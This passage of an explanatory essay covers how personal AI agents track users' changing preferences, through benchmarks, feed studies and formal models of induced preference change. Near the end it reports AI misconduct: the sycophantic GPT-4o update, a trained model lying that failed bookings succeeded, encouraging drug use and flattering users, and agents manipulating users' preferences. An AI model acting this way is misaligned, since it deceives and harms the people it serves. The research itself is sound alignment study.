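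At a = 0.1, an estimate that starts at 0.8 takes five refusals in a row to fall below 0.5. If John hasn't changed, the chance that he refuses any given five suggestions in a row is about 1 in 3,000. But if he has changed, the agent makes at least five bad suggestions before it stops.

### When nobody knows whether there has been a change

An agent that knew when its user's preferences changed could discard the older evidence and learn the new preferences quickly. Usually, an agent has only the user's refusals, which might be noise.

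Suppose John accepts 80% of suggested runs while he likes running and 20% once he has lost interest. Each refusal multiplies the odds that he has lost interest by four. If the agent initially puts that chance at 2%, three refusals in a row raise it to 57%. If it starts at 20%, a single refusal raises it to 50%. How quickly the agent should revise its model therefore depends on how often people change, and the surveys in *HorizonBench* give only a rough idea of that.

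*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives another rough idea of how often interests change, based on a million records of real users' activity. Of 1,554 sustained patterns of interest, 77% were reinforced over time, 8% were emerging and 13% were fading. A low learning rate suits the reinforced interests and a higher one suits the emerging and fading ones, but it isn't clear in advance which group an interest belongs to. The figures measure engagement, which can fade without a change in taste.

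An agent can keep two estimates of the user's preferences, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly, and ask the user when the two differ. A statement like "I've gone off running" is more useful than a long series of refusals because it tells the agent what has changed.

### Questions before acting, corrections after

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an agent that learns from such remarks. Their system, PAHF, keeps short written notes about each user and handles a request in three steps:

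1. It searches its notes. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks one question and saves the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it. A language model decides whether the correction contains anything worth keeping, then either rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one.

In one example, Kate says that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy and asks for a drink, and the agent brings a Coke. She explains that she prefers tea when sleepy, so the agent brings tea the next time she is sleepy, but by then she has switched to coffee. The first correction narrows a preference that was too broad, and the second replaces one that is out of date.

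The researchers tested PAHF in four phases:

1. The agent starts without notes and learns from questions and corrections over five rounds.
2. It handles new requests from the same users without any feedback.
3. The users' preferences change, and the agent repeats the requests from the first phase with feedback.
4. It handles new requests under the changed preferences, again without feedback.

In one set of tasks, a simulated robot fetches or puts away objects for 40 users. Their preferences are deliberately unusual and depend on circumstances. One user, Alex, normally likes black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy. In the other set, the agent shops for 20 users, choosing one of three products or none. A product is acceptable only if all its features are, and many products have a single unacceptable feature. Language models simulate the users, except that a rule-based program gives the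 corrections in the shopping tasks.

Liang and colleagues compared PAHF with an agent that had no memory, one that could only ask questions and one that learned only from corrections. All of them used GPT-4o, a fairly old model. The table shows the percentage of requests they handled correctly in the two phases without feedback:

| Agent | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
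|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

(The paper's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as robot scores after the change, but its table shows that they come from before it.)

After the users' preferences changed, the questions-only robot did worse than the one without memory, probably in part because the new preferences were easier to guess. The researchers reversed each user's reasoning, and the reverse of an odd preference is often a common one. For example, the new Alex wants an energy drink when drowsy. A robot without memory might well guess this, but one with notes on the old Alex still brings herbal tea.

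Corrections account for nearly all of PAHF's recovery in the robot tasks, where adding questions raised the final score by only half a point. Questions help most at the beginning, because they prevent many of the mistakes that the corrections-only agent must make to learn. In the shopping tasks, every agent with a memory scored much higher after the change than before it. The two phases therefore seem to differ in difficulty or in how much practice the agents had had, so scores can be compared safely only within a column.

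### Why a confident agent doesn't ask

PAHF asks a question when its notes have a gap, so an outdated note doesn't prompt one. In one published transcript, a user named Avery has told the questions-only agent that her favourite drink is herbal tea. She later switches to coffee and asks for her favourite drink again. The agent finds the note about tea, sees nothing ambiguous in the request and brings tea. It repeats the mistake in the final phase because it can't record complaints.

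A better language model doesn't fix this. When Liang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, PAHF's robot score after the preference change rose from 68.8% to 78.8%, but the questions-only agent stayed at about 35%. *Towards Proactive Personalization of LLMs through Profile Customization for Individual Users* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with the same weakness. It searches its profile of the user and asks a question only if it finds no related preference.

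If there are signs that a stored preference has changed, an agent could instead ask the user about it. People seem to want this. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, annotators compared possible replies in 500 conversations. They favoured acting directly on a preference in 90% of their choices when it was well established, but in only 8.5% when it had become uncertain. In the uncertain cases, 82% of choices favoured a reply that asked, checked or offered options without committing to one.

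The eight language models in that study acted on the old preference in 59% of replies when that preference was uncertain and 52% when the user had revised it. Given four replies to an uncertain case, two of them suitable, the models picked a suitable one 82% of the time, but they wrote one themselves only 37% of the time. When the researchers told them which approach to take, they followed it on 95% of turns.

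Four small models took a suitable approach 48.0% of the time before training and 55.5% after ordinary training. A reward for matching what people prefer in each situation raised this to 65.5%. About a third of replies still took the wrong approach, and the method needs training data in which someone has labelled each preference as established, uncertain or revised.

### One mistake per change, in theory

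Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using both kinds of feedback. Suppose the user makes T requests, their preferences change at most K times, and a fraction γ of the requests are ambiguous to the agent. For each ambiguous request, the agent may ask k questions with m possible answers each. Up to a constant factor, the expected number of mistakes is then at most:

K + γT / mᵏ

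The first term allows one mistake per change, after which a correction fixes the agent's error. The second covers ambiguous requests that the agent still gets wrong after asking.

An agent that never uses corrections does much worse. Suppose there are two possible actions, the right one switches at a random moment, and the requests look the same before and after. The agent can't detect the switch, so whatever it does, it will make at least T/4 mistakes on average over T requests, or 25 in 100.

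The result depends on several assumptions:

- Users answer questions truthfully and without error.
- Every answer cuts the probability of the remaining wrong possibilities to at most 1/m of what it was.
- A correction follows every mistake on an unambiguous request, and it tells the agent enough to get all later unambiguous requests right until the next change.
- An agent never asks about a request that it considers unambiguous.

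The third assumption fails in the researchers' own tests. Alex's preferences about drinks and storage change together, but the robot can't learn which shelf to use from a correction about herbal tea. In the shopping tasks, the agent learns from a correction only which feature was unacceptable. One change can therefore require many corrections, which helps explain why PAHF still gets about 30% of requests wrong.

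The last assumption matters most for designers. The argument shows that corrections are necessary for an agent that doesn't ask when it is confident, but the agent could ask more often. If it checked a settled preference on every tenth request, it would notice a change within ten requests even if the user never complained. The user would have to answer ten questions per hundred requests for each preference, so regular checks make sense only for preferences that are important or likely to change.

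### Corrections that leave out the reason

PAHF's simulated users give unusually helpful corrections. Avery, for example, says that she used to prefer herbal tea and now prefers coffee. A real person is more likely to say "No, coffee", which might apply from now on or only this morning. *AdaMem* (2026) distinguishes feedback that states the underlying preference from feedback that gives only the right answer and leaves the agent to infer the rule. *TellOnce* (2026), which concerns coding agents, stores each correction as a rule with a defined scope that later feedback can revise. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real corrections can also be inconsistent or mistaken, but PAHF has no method for handling such corrections.

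*Why Bother Me Again?* suggests how much harder it is to learn from reactions. Its four simulated users have preferences about how an agent should work with them, such as whether it should get approval before acting. They never state these as settings but object when the agent does something they dislike. Each user has 99 sessions over four months, during which five of their preferences change.

The test counts a changed preference as learned only if the agent chooses correctly both before and after the change. The best memory system, a text file that the agent reads in full, did this in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for agents without memory. Three systems that retrieve stored material by similarity scored between 10.8% and 15.0%. Agents that were told the current preference scored 98.3%, so the difficulty is in learning it from the user's reactions.

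In one case, a user objected to a reminder that the agent had sent unprompted. All four memory systems stored the objection. When the agents next had to decide whether to contact the user unprompted, one retrieval system returned the old reminder without the objection, and the other two returned unrelated events. The agents using these three systems all chose to be highly proactive. The agent with the text file saw the objection and held back.

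### A user whose tastes change over 20 tasks

The choice between a maintained summary and a search of old records also matters in *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built with the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Its agents order deliveries, arrange visits to shops and restaurants, and book travel for 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences. According to the benchmark's website, each user has 10 to 20 tasks, for a total of 819.

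Between tasks, the agent receives new conversations and records of the user's searches, purchases and reviews. These may show that a preference has appeared, changed or disappeared. About a fifth of the records are misleading, such as orders the user placed for someone else. The simulated user doesn't reveal its preferences directly, so the agent can't rely on the clear corrections that PAHF receives.

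Each model worked with one of three kinds of memory:

- **Full history.** The model reads all the records.
- **Maintained summary.** After each batch of records, the model rewrites a summary of up to about 4,000 tokens, keeping what is still valid and replacing what has changed.
- **Retrieval.** A similarity search returns up to eight passages from the old records.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score with the full history, 50.3%, but completed only 33.7% of tasks on all four attempts. It scored 45.4% with a summary and 43.0% with retrieval. The leaderboard dates from May 2026 and doesn't include today's strongest models.

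The researchers write that most models did worse with memory than with the full history. With a summary, 14 of 27 model configurations scored higher, but the strongest models all scored lower. This may be because a shorter text helps weak models but leaves out details that strong ones could have used.

Better memory would solve only part of the problem. Even when given the correct preferences, the DeepSeek models averaged 52.7% and the Claude models 51.2%. The agents also often failed to ask for missing information. For example, one user drinks strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon, and orders a coffee for a meeting without saying when it is. On tasks like this, the Claude models averaged 27.4%, compared with 46.0% on ordinary tasks.

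The paper follows one user, a 26-year-old woman in the Chinese city of Jinzhou, through 20 tasks. She switches from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes in March, starts to like durian in the summer and stops eating pork late in the year. Throughout, she wants deliveries only from shops rated at least 4.3.

| Task | Maintained summary | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| June | Records the switch to light Cantonese food | Returns old orders for spicy food |
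| September | Includes durian and the 4.3 minimum | Finds durian but not the minimum |
| December | Excludes pork and has a new 35-minute limit for quick purchases | Returns old pork orders and a 30-minute limit |

In September she asks for a Cantonese sweet soup. Two shops sell a room-temperature durian soup under the same name, one rated 5.0 and the other 4.0. The agent with the summary orders from the higher-rated shop. The agent with retrieval remembers the durian but orders from the lower-rated one without checking its rating, and fails the task.

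The rule that it missed had never changed, but it had little in common with a request for dessert.

Over one user's 20 tasks, the agent with the summary scored 0.18 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is large, but the researchers chose her to illustrate the difference. Across all users, Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 2.4 points from using a summary instead of retrieval. Summaries can also lose changes in a user's preferences, as happened when the models in *HorizonBench* answered from their own notes.

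### Mistakes that a correction can't undo

An agent that learns from corrections makes a mistake before each lesson, and the user bears the consequences. These are minor when the agent brings Kate the wrong drink. A laptop with the wrong features is more trouble because she has to return it, and a message sent to the wrong relative can't be unsent. *Why Bother Me Again?* describes a user who starts to require confirmation after an agent sends a message too early, which protects the next message but not the one already sent. PAHF's error measure counts every mistake equally, so it can't show whether an agent avoids the serious ones.

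Users also have to notice the mistake. The woman in Jinzhou might eat her soup without learning that the shop was rated 4.0. If users correct only one mistake in four, an agent that needs one correction will make four mistakes on average after each change.

An agent can reduce these costs by comparing the risk of a mistake with the nuisance of a question. If p is the chance that a stored preference no longer applies, and a question would settle the matter, it should ask when:

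p × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

Suppose the wrong drink is five times as bad as an unnecessary question, and a message sent by mistake is 500 times as bad. The agent should then check the drink only if p, the probability that the user has changed, is above 20%, but check the message if p is above 0.2%. A rough estimate of p is enough. As the focus groups described earlier showed, asking a question also has a downside, and its size depends on how the agent asks.

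For actions that are hard to reverse, the agent can show the user a draft message or the contents of a shopping basket and wait for approval. The user can then correct an actual choice before it does harm. However, *Why Bother Me Again?* notes that current agent software often has no built-in way to hold an action until the user approves it, so its researchers had to add one.

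## Systems that learn from what users do rather than what they want

An agent that waits for approval can still go wrong if the user approves something they will regret. Someone who is trying to eat better may accept a suggested pizza every Friday, and an agent that learns from acceptances will keep suggesting pizza. Economists call such choices revealed preferences, as opposed to the stated preferences people report when asked. When the two disagree, the agent has to decide which to follow.

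Much of the evidence comes from social media feeds and chatbots. A feed doesn't give advice, but it uses a learned profile to choose what each person sees, and that profile can fail to fit the user in the same way a personal agent's model can.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

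They model a person scrolling through a feed as two selves. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long. The model uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
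- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A visit begins with items that the reflective self wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes W. In total:

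items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five videos, with a net value of 10. The company running the feed then makes its videos more moreish but no better:

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
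| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Viewing nearly triples while the user loses 90% of the value. To a company that measures only viewing, every step looks like an improvement until the user suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with zero net value.

Longer visits can also be good for the user. If p stays at 0 and better videos raise q to 0.9, the user watches ten videos with a net value of 20. With q at 0.8 and p at about 0.83, the user also watches ten, but their net value is 5. Because both visits are the same length, the company can't use length to tell them apart.

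The company in this model is trying to make its users happy, and its only mistake is to assume that what they do is what they want. A personal agent with no advertising to sell could make the same mistake, even with a user who never acts on impulse, because people also stay longer when a task takes longer. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

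One proposal is to ask users how long they wanted to stay. For example, someone who wanted to watch five videos but watched 14 has watched nine too many, which implies that p is 0.9. However, the model is purely theoretical and leaves out how past use can change a person.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's algorithm chose tweets that people said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said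 whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed, but users rated its tweets only slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political tweets in the engagement feed 0.18 standard deviations lower.

Tweets in the engagement feed also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political sides (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). The chronological feed came from the same accounts that users followed, so their choices of whom to follow can't fully explain these differences.

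Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant had rated highest out of about 20. Its tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so the feed was apparently more pleasant partly because readers had preferred tweets that agreed with them. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed.

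This drawback may be avoidable. Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of the 20 tweets, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, attacks became much less common and readers saw no more of their own side than before.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) also gives some grounds for optimism. The researchers chose 20 young adults who had engaged with low-quality news despite giving it little or no place in their ideal feed, and asked them to assemble a feed for an invented person. These feeds were about as politically mixed as a feed ranked by engagement, and contained news from more trustworthy sources. But people may choose more balanced news for someone else than for themselves.

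### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

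OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. The company's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Because the update made several changes at once, it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

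OpenAI's checks before the launch had a similar weakness. The model did well in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. It therefore used people's immediate approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked.

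A thumbs-up doesn't necessarily show what a person wants on reflection, even though it is a deliberate judgement and lingering on a video is not. When people answer also matters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people rated a sycophantic model higher for quality and trust and were more willing to use it again, even though talking to it made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

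*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in users' ratings of Claude. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when Claude had actually distorted someone's value judgements or actions, but stayed above average when it had distorted their beliefs, perhaps because people with a false belief don't know that it is false.

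After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it would test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. By August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Long-term usefulness is harder to measure than immediate approval because users may not discover for months that advice was bad.

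### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose more than what they say. People may not do what they say they will, and they may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Stated wishes can also be aspirational. Many people would like to be the sort of person who reads long articles about trade policy, without wanting to read one tonight.

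There is also a moral objection. A system that overrides people's choices for their own good is paternalistic, and someone has to decide what is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues don't settle this, because they treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. But the reflective self can also be wrong. It may be anxious or too strict, and half an hour of silly videos after a hard day may be time well spent.

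Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, ran an experiment that supports parts of both arguments. They first asked 898 people how much they would actually like to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally like to. They used the answers to train models that predicted both. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles, and most of them then received a recommendation from the remaining ten that matched either their predicted actual preference or their predicted ideal one. (A control group received a random article.) For 2,504 people, the two kinds of recommendation differed:

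| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People do enjoy what they are drawn to, as defenders of behavioural data say, but participants also rated the ideal recommendations as more helpful and were willing to pay about a fifth more for a service that made them. The evidence is limited because each person read only one article and reported how they felt immediately afterwards. Some may have felt better off just because the article seemed like the kind that would be good for them.

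The experiment also shows how a system can respect people's ideals without much paternalism. The models predicted each participant's own ideal, not the researchers' idea of good reading, and participants could reject the recommendation, as 60% did. Declining to promote a choice is also less paternalistic than forbidding it.

Khambatta and colleagues still used behavioural data. Their models predicted people's ideals from how they reacted to other articles, including whether they wanted to read them now or save them for later. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence of what someone wants, as long as the system's goal isn't just to produce more of that behaviour. For many everyday choices, what users do will match what they want, and asking would only waste their time.

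Companies may still be reluctant to stop optimising for engagement. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram when Meta tested feeds closer to chronological order in 2020. Time spent doesn't always fall, though. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), re-ranking feeds to reduce polarisation lowered the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but raised it on X.

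### When the user is trying to change

A shopping agent that reorders from past purchases will offer cigarettes in the first week after someone quits, when they are hardest to refuse. Past behaviour is usually a decent guide to what people with settled habits want, but when someone is trying to change, the agent has only a record of the old habit. Chen and colleagues see this defect in learning from behaviour.

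Lapses then make the record a worse guide to what the user wants. Suppose a user wants to watch fewer video game clips, which make up 20% of their feed, but still watches each one three times as long as other clips. If each topic's share of the clips in the feed is set to its share of viewing time the week before, gaming clips will take up 43% of the user's viewing time in the first week, 69% in the second and 87% in the third.

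Suppose the user makes progress and watches gaming clips only twice as long as the others. The share still rises, to 67% by the third week. It falls only once they watch gaming clips for less time than other clips, and by then they have largely broken the habit without help from the feed. Real feeds are more complicated, but any system that rewards viewing time in this way will work against the user when they most need support.

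*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension meant to counteract this on YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users list what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid, and the extension asks them brief questions as they watch. It adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's algorithm learns the stated preferences.

In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version without prompts, which left them to update their preferences and start the simulated viewing themselves. Videos that users wanted to see more of made up 49% of the feed with Compass and 20% with the other version. One participant, whose feed was full of classic rock, began to see videos about music production after asking for them. The seven people without prompts refined their preferences only once between them, and one forgot that the system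 existed.

However, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they saw of the content they wanted to avoid. This is discouraging for someone who wants to break a habit, although a study of 15 people could easily miss a real difference.

Adding new material may still help, because people who give something up often need to find a replacement. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that people often have to experience things to discover what they value, and that narrow exposure can prevent this. A user whose feed is 87% gaming clips has little chance to find out what else they like. (Whether repeated exposure also changes what they want is a separate problem.)

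A personal agent is less likely to mistake a lapse for a preference if it stores what the user wants to do separately from what they do. If someone who has quit smoking buys a packet of cigarettes, the agent can record the purchase without putting cigarettes back on the weekly list. After several lapses, it should ask whether the user still wants to give up smoking, because it can't tell from the purchases alone.

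## Agents that change the preferences they serve

A feed full of gaming clips may hide a user's other interests and also make them like gaming more. This second effect, in which the agent changes what the user wants, is called induced preference change. It is harder to notice than an outdated user model because the user ends up matching the model. They accept the suggestions, have nothing to correct and say they are satisfied.

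*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly content, although the Alice who made the request would be horrified.

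Influence isn't always bad. People use tutors, therapists and exercise apps partly because they want to change. But it is hard to say which changes an agent should be allowed to cause.

### Preferences that the agent can move

The standard model of an agent that plans ahead is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step and never changes. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

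Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a set of "cognitive states", written θ, each with its own reward function R_θ. The agent's action aₜ can affect both the world s and the person θ:

probability of the next world and person = T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how someone rates what the agent does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. It therefore combines the behaviour they want from the agent with passing internal states. Carroll and colleagues accept this because current methods of learning from people's ratings can't reliably separate the two.

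An ordinary decision process can treat Alice's preferences as one more fact about the world, but someone must still decide whether to judge each meal by her old preferences or her new ones. The obvious choice is to use the preferences she has at the time, but this gives the agent a reason to change them.

### Two weeks of meals

An invented example shows why. Each week, the agent can plan healthy meals, or reassure Alice that her diet is fine and order takeaways. She starts out health-conscious. A week of reassurance makes her relaxed about food, and she stays that way. Her rating of each week depends on which Alice is judging:

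| | Healthy meals | Reassurance and takeaways |
|---|---|---|
| Health-conscious Alice | 5 | −2 |
| Relaxed Alice | 2 | 15 |

The totals over two weeks are:

| Plan | Rated by Alice as she is each week | Rated by Alice as she was at the start | Rated by Alice as she is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, healthy | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Healthy, takeaways | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 | 2 + 15 = 17 |
| Takeaways, takeaways | −2 + 15 = 13 | −4 | 15 + 15 = 30 |

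An agent that adds up the ratings as they come in will choose two weeks of takeaways. It accepts a bad first week because Alice is much easier to please in the second. By her original standards, this is the worst plan in the table.

Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if the numbers are right, concluding that Alice is better off assumes that ratings can be added up over time and that 15 points from the relaxed Alice are comparable with 5 from the health-conscious one. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Alice could also rate strategically. If the health-conscious Alice knew what was coming, she could rate takeaways at −6, which would bring the total down to 9 and make healthy meals the better plan. The relaxed Alice could then raise her own rating, and so on without end.

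### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an agent might pursue. In the table, r(θ, t) is the rating a person in cognitive state θ would give step t. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step t, and ends in state θ_H. "Inaction" means the agent does nothing throughout.

| Whose preferences count | Objective | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|
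| The initial person's | Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) |
| The current person's | Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) |
| | Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the next step only |
| The final person's | Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) |
| Those the person would have had without the agent | Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × r(θ, t) |
| | Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), but only with policies that leave preferences developing as they would under inaction |
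| Those of one version chosen in advance, θ* | Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t) |
| Every version the person could become | ParetoUD | No single total. The policy must be at least as good as inaction for every θ, and no other such policy may be better for one θ without being worse for another |

They try these out on small invented cases. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the agent shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. Derek dreams of being a poet and does nothing about it. The agent could motivate him, but he would hate the life once he had it. In a third case, clickbait gets a high rating at first and then leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. The agent's best policy depends heavily on the objective:

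| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Show it |
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone | Show it only at the last step |
| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Show it until the user is disillusioned |
| Final reward | Convert him | Push him into poetry | Show news instead |
| Natural shifts reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Show it |
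| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news instead |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news instead |

(Privileged reward depends on which version of the person someone has chosen.)

An agent that serves its user's initial preferences gains nothing by making Alice easier to please, but it would make Derek miserable by serving his original ambition. Such an agent can also stop people from changing when they otherwise would. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. A robot that serves a player's initial liking for delivering plates has a reason to block access to the onions, in case the player tries working with them and comes to like it. An exercise agent built this way might keep John away from the yoga class.

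The two objectives that avoid every bad outcome in the table do so by never acting, which would make an assistant safe but useless. (Showing ordinary news counts as inaction in the clickbait case.) Across Carroll and colleagues' five cases, constrained real-time reward leads to inaction in all five and ParetoUD in four.

ParetoUD doesn't rule out all unwelcome influence either. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 with both versions of Alice, while a week of healthy meals followed by a week of takeaways scores 3 with the health-conscious Alice and 17 with the relaxed one. The plan qualifies because both scores are above 0 and no other permitted plan is better for one Alice without being worse for the other. Yet it changes her preferences, and the Alice who asked for help would much rather have had two healthy weeks. If an agent is useful enough, it can influence its user in unwelcome ways and still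 leave every version of the user better off than with no agent.

The case of Diana shows a deeper problem. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her into a workout, she will feel energised, be glad of the nudge, and want more nudges in future, even when she is tired. The ratings in Diana's case are identical to those in Bob's. Many people would want the agent to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that looks only at the ratings and how they change can do both, so someone has to judge that exercise is a better influence than conspiracy theories.

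Users could make some of these judgements themselves by saying in advance how they want an agent to influence them. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to represent such wishes directly. That would help with Diana, who could ask on a good day to be nudged. It would help less with Alice, who gave instructions in advance and may later want to withdraw them, either for good reasons or because the agent has worn her down.

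### How far ahead the agent plans

In the example of Alice's meals, an agent that planned one week at a time would choose healthy meals, because they score 5 and takeaways score −2. It takes a two-week plan to make the influence pay. For Bob, the ratings are 10 per step for leaving him alone and −100 for the first conspiracy theory, then 100 for each one after that. Over H steps, the totals are:

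leaving him alone = 10H

converting him = −100 + 100(H − 1)

Over two steps, the agent scores 0 if it converts him and 20 if it doesn't, but over three steps it scores 100 if it converts him and 30 if it doesn't. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward in a simple setting where the change is permanent. If the average rating after the change is higher than any the agent could achieve without it, causing the change always gives a higher total when the agent plans far enough ahead.

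This seems to favour short-sighted agents, which also have less time to carry out elaborate manipulation. However, clickbait is the best choice for an agent that looks only one step ahead and a poor one for an agent that accounts for the user's later disillusionment. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

As an agent plans further ahead, influencing the person can go from being the worse choice to the better one and back again. In another of their examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the points per step turn negative. Influence earns more in total only for agents that plan between 6 and 15 steps ahead. A developer who doesn't know how the rewards from a particular kind of influence change over time therefore can't make an agent safe just by choosing how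 far ahead it plans.

### What happens in training

All of this concerns what an ideal planner would do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether actual language models learn to influence users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. There were four kinds of conversation:

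- **Therapy.** Users who wanted to do something harmful rated the model highly if it supported them. It learned to encourage drug use and violence.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
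- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned them too.

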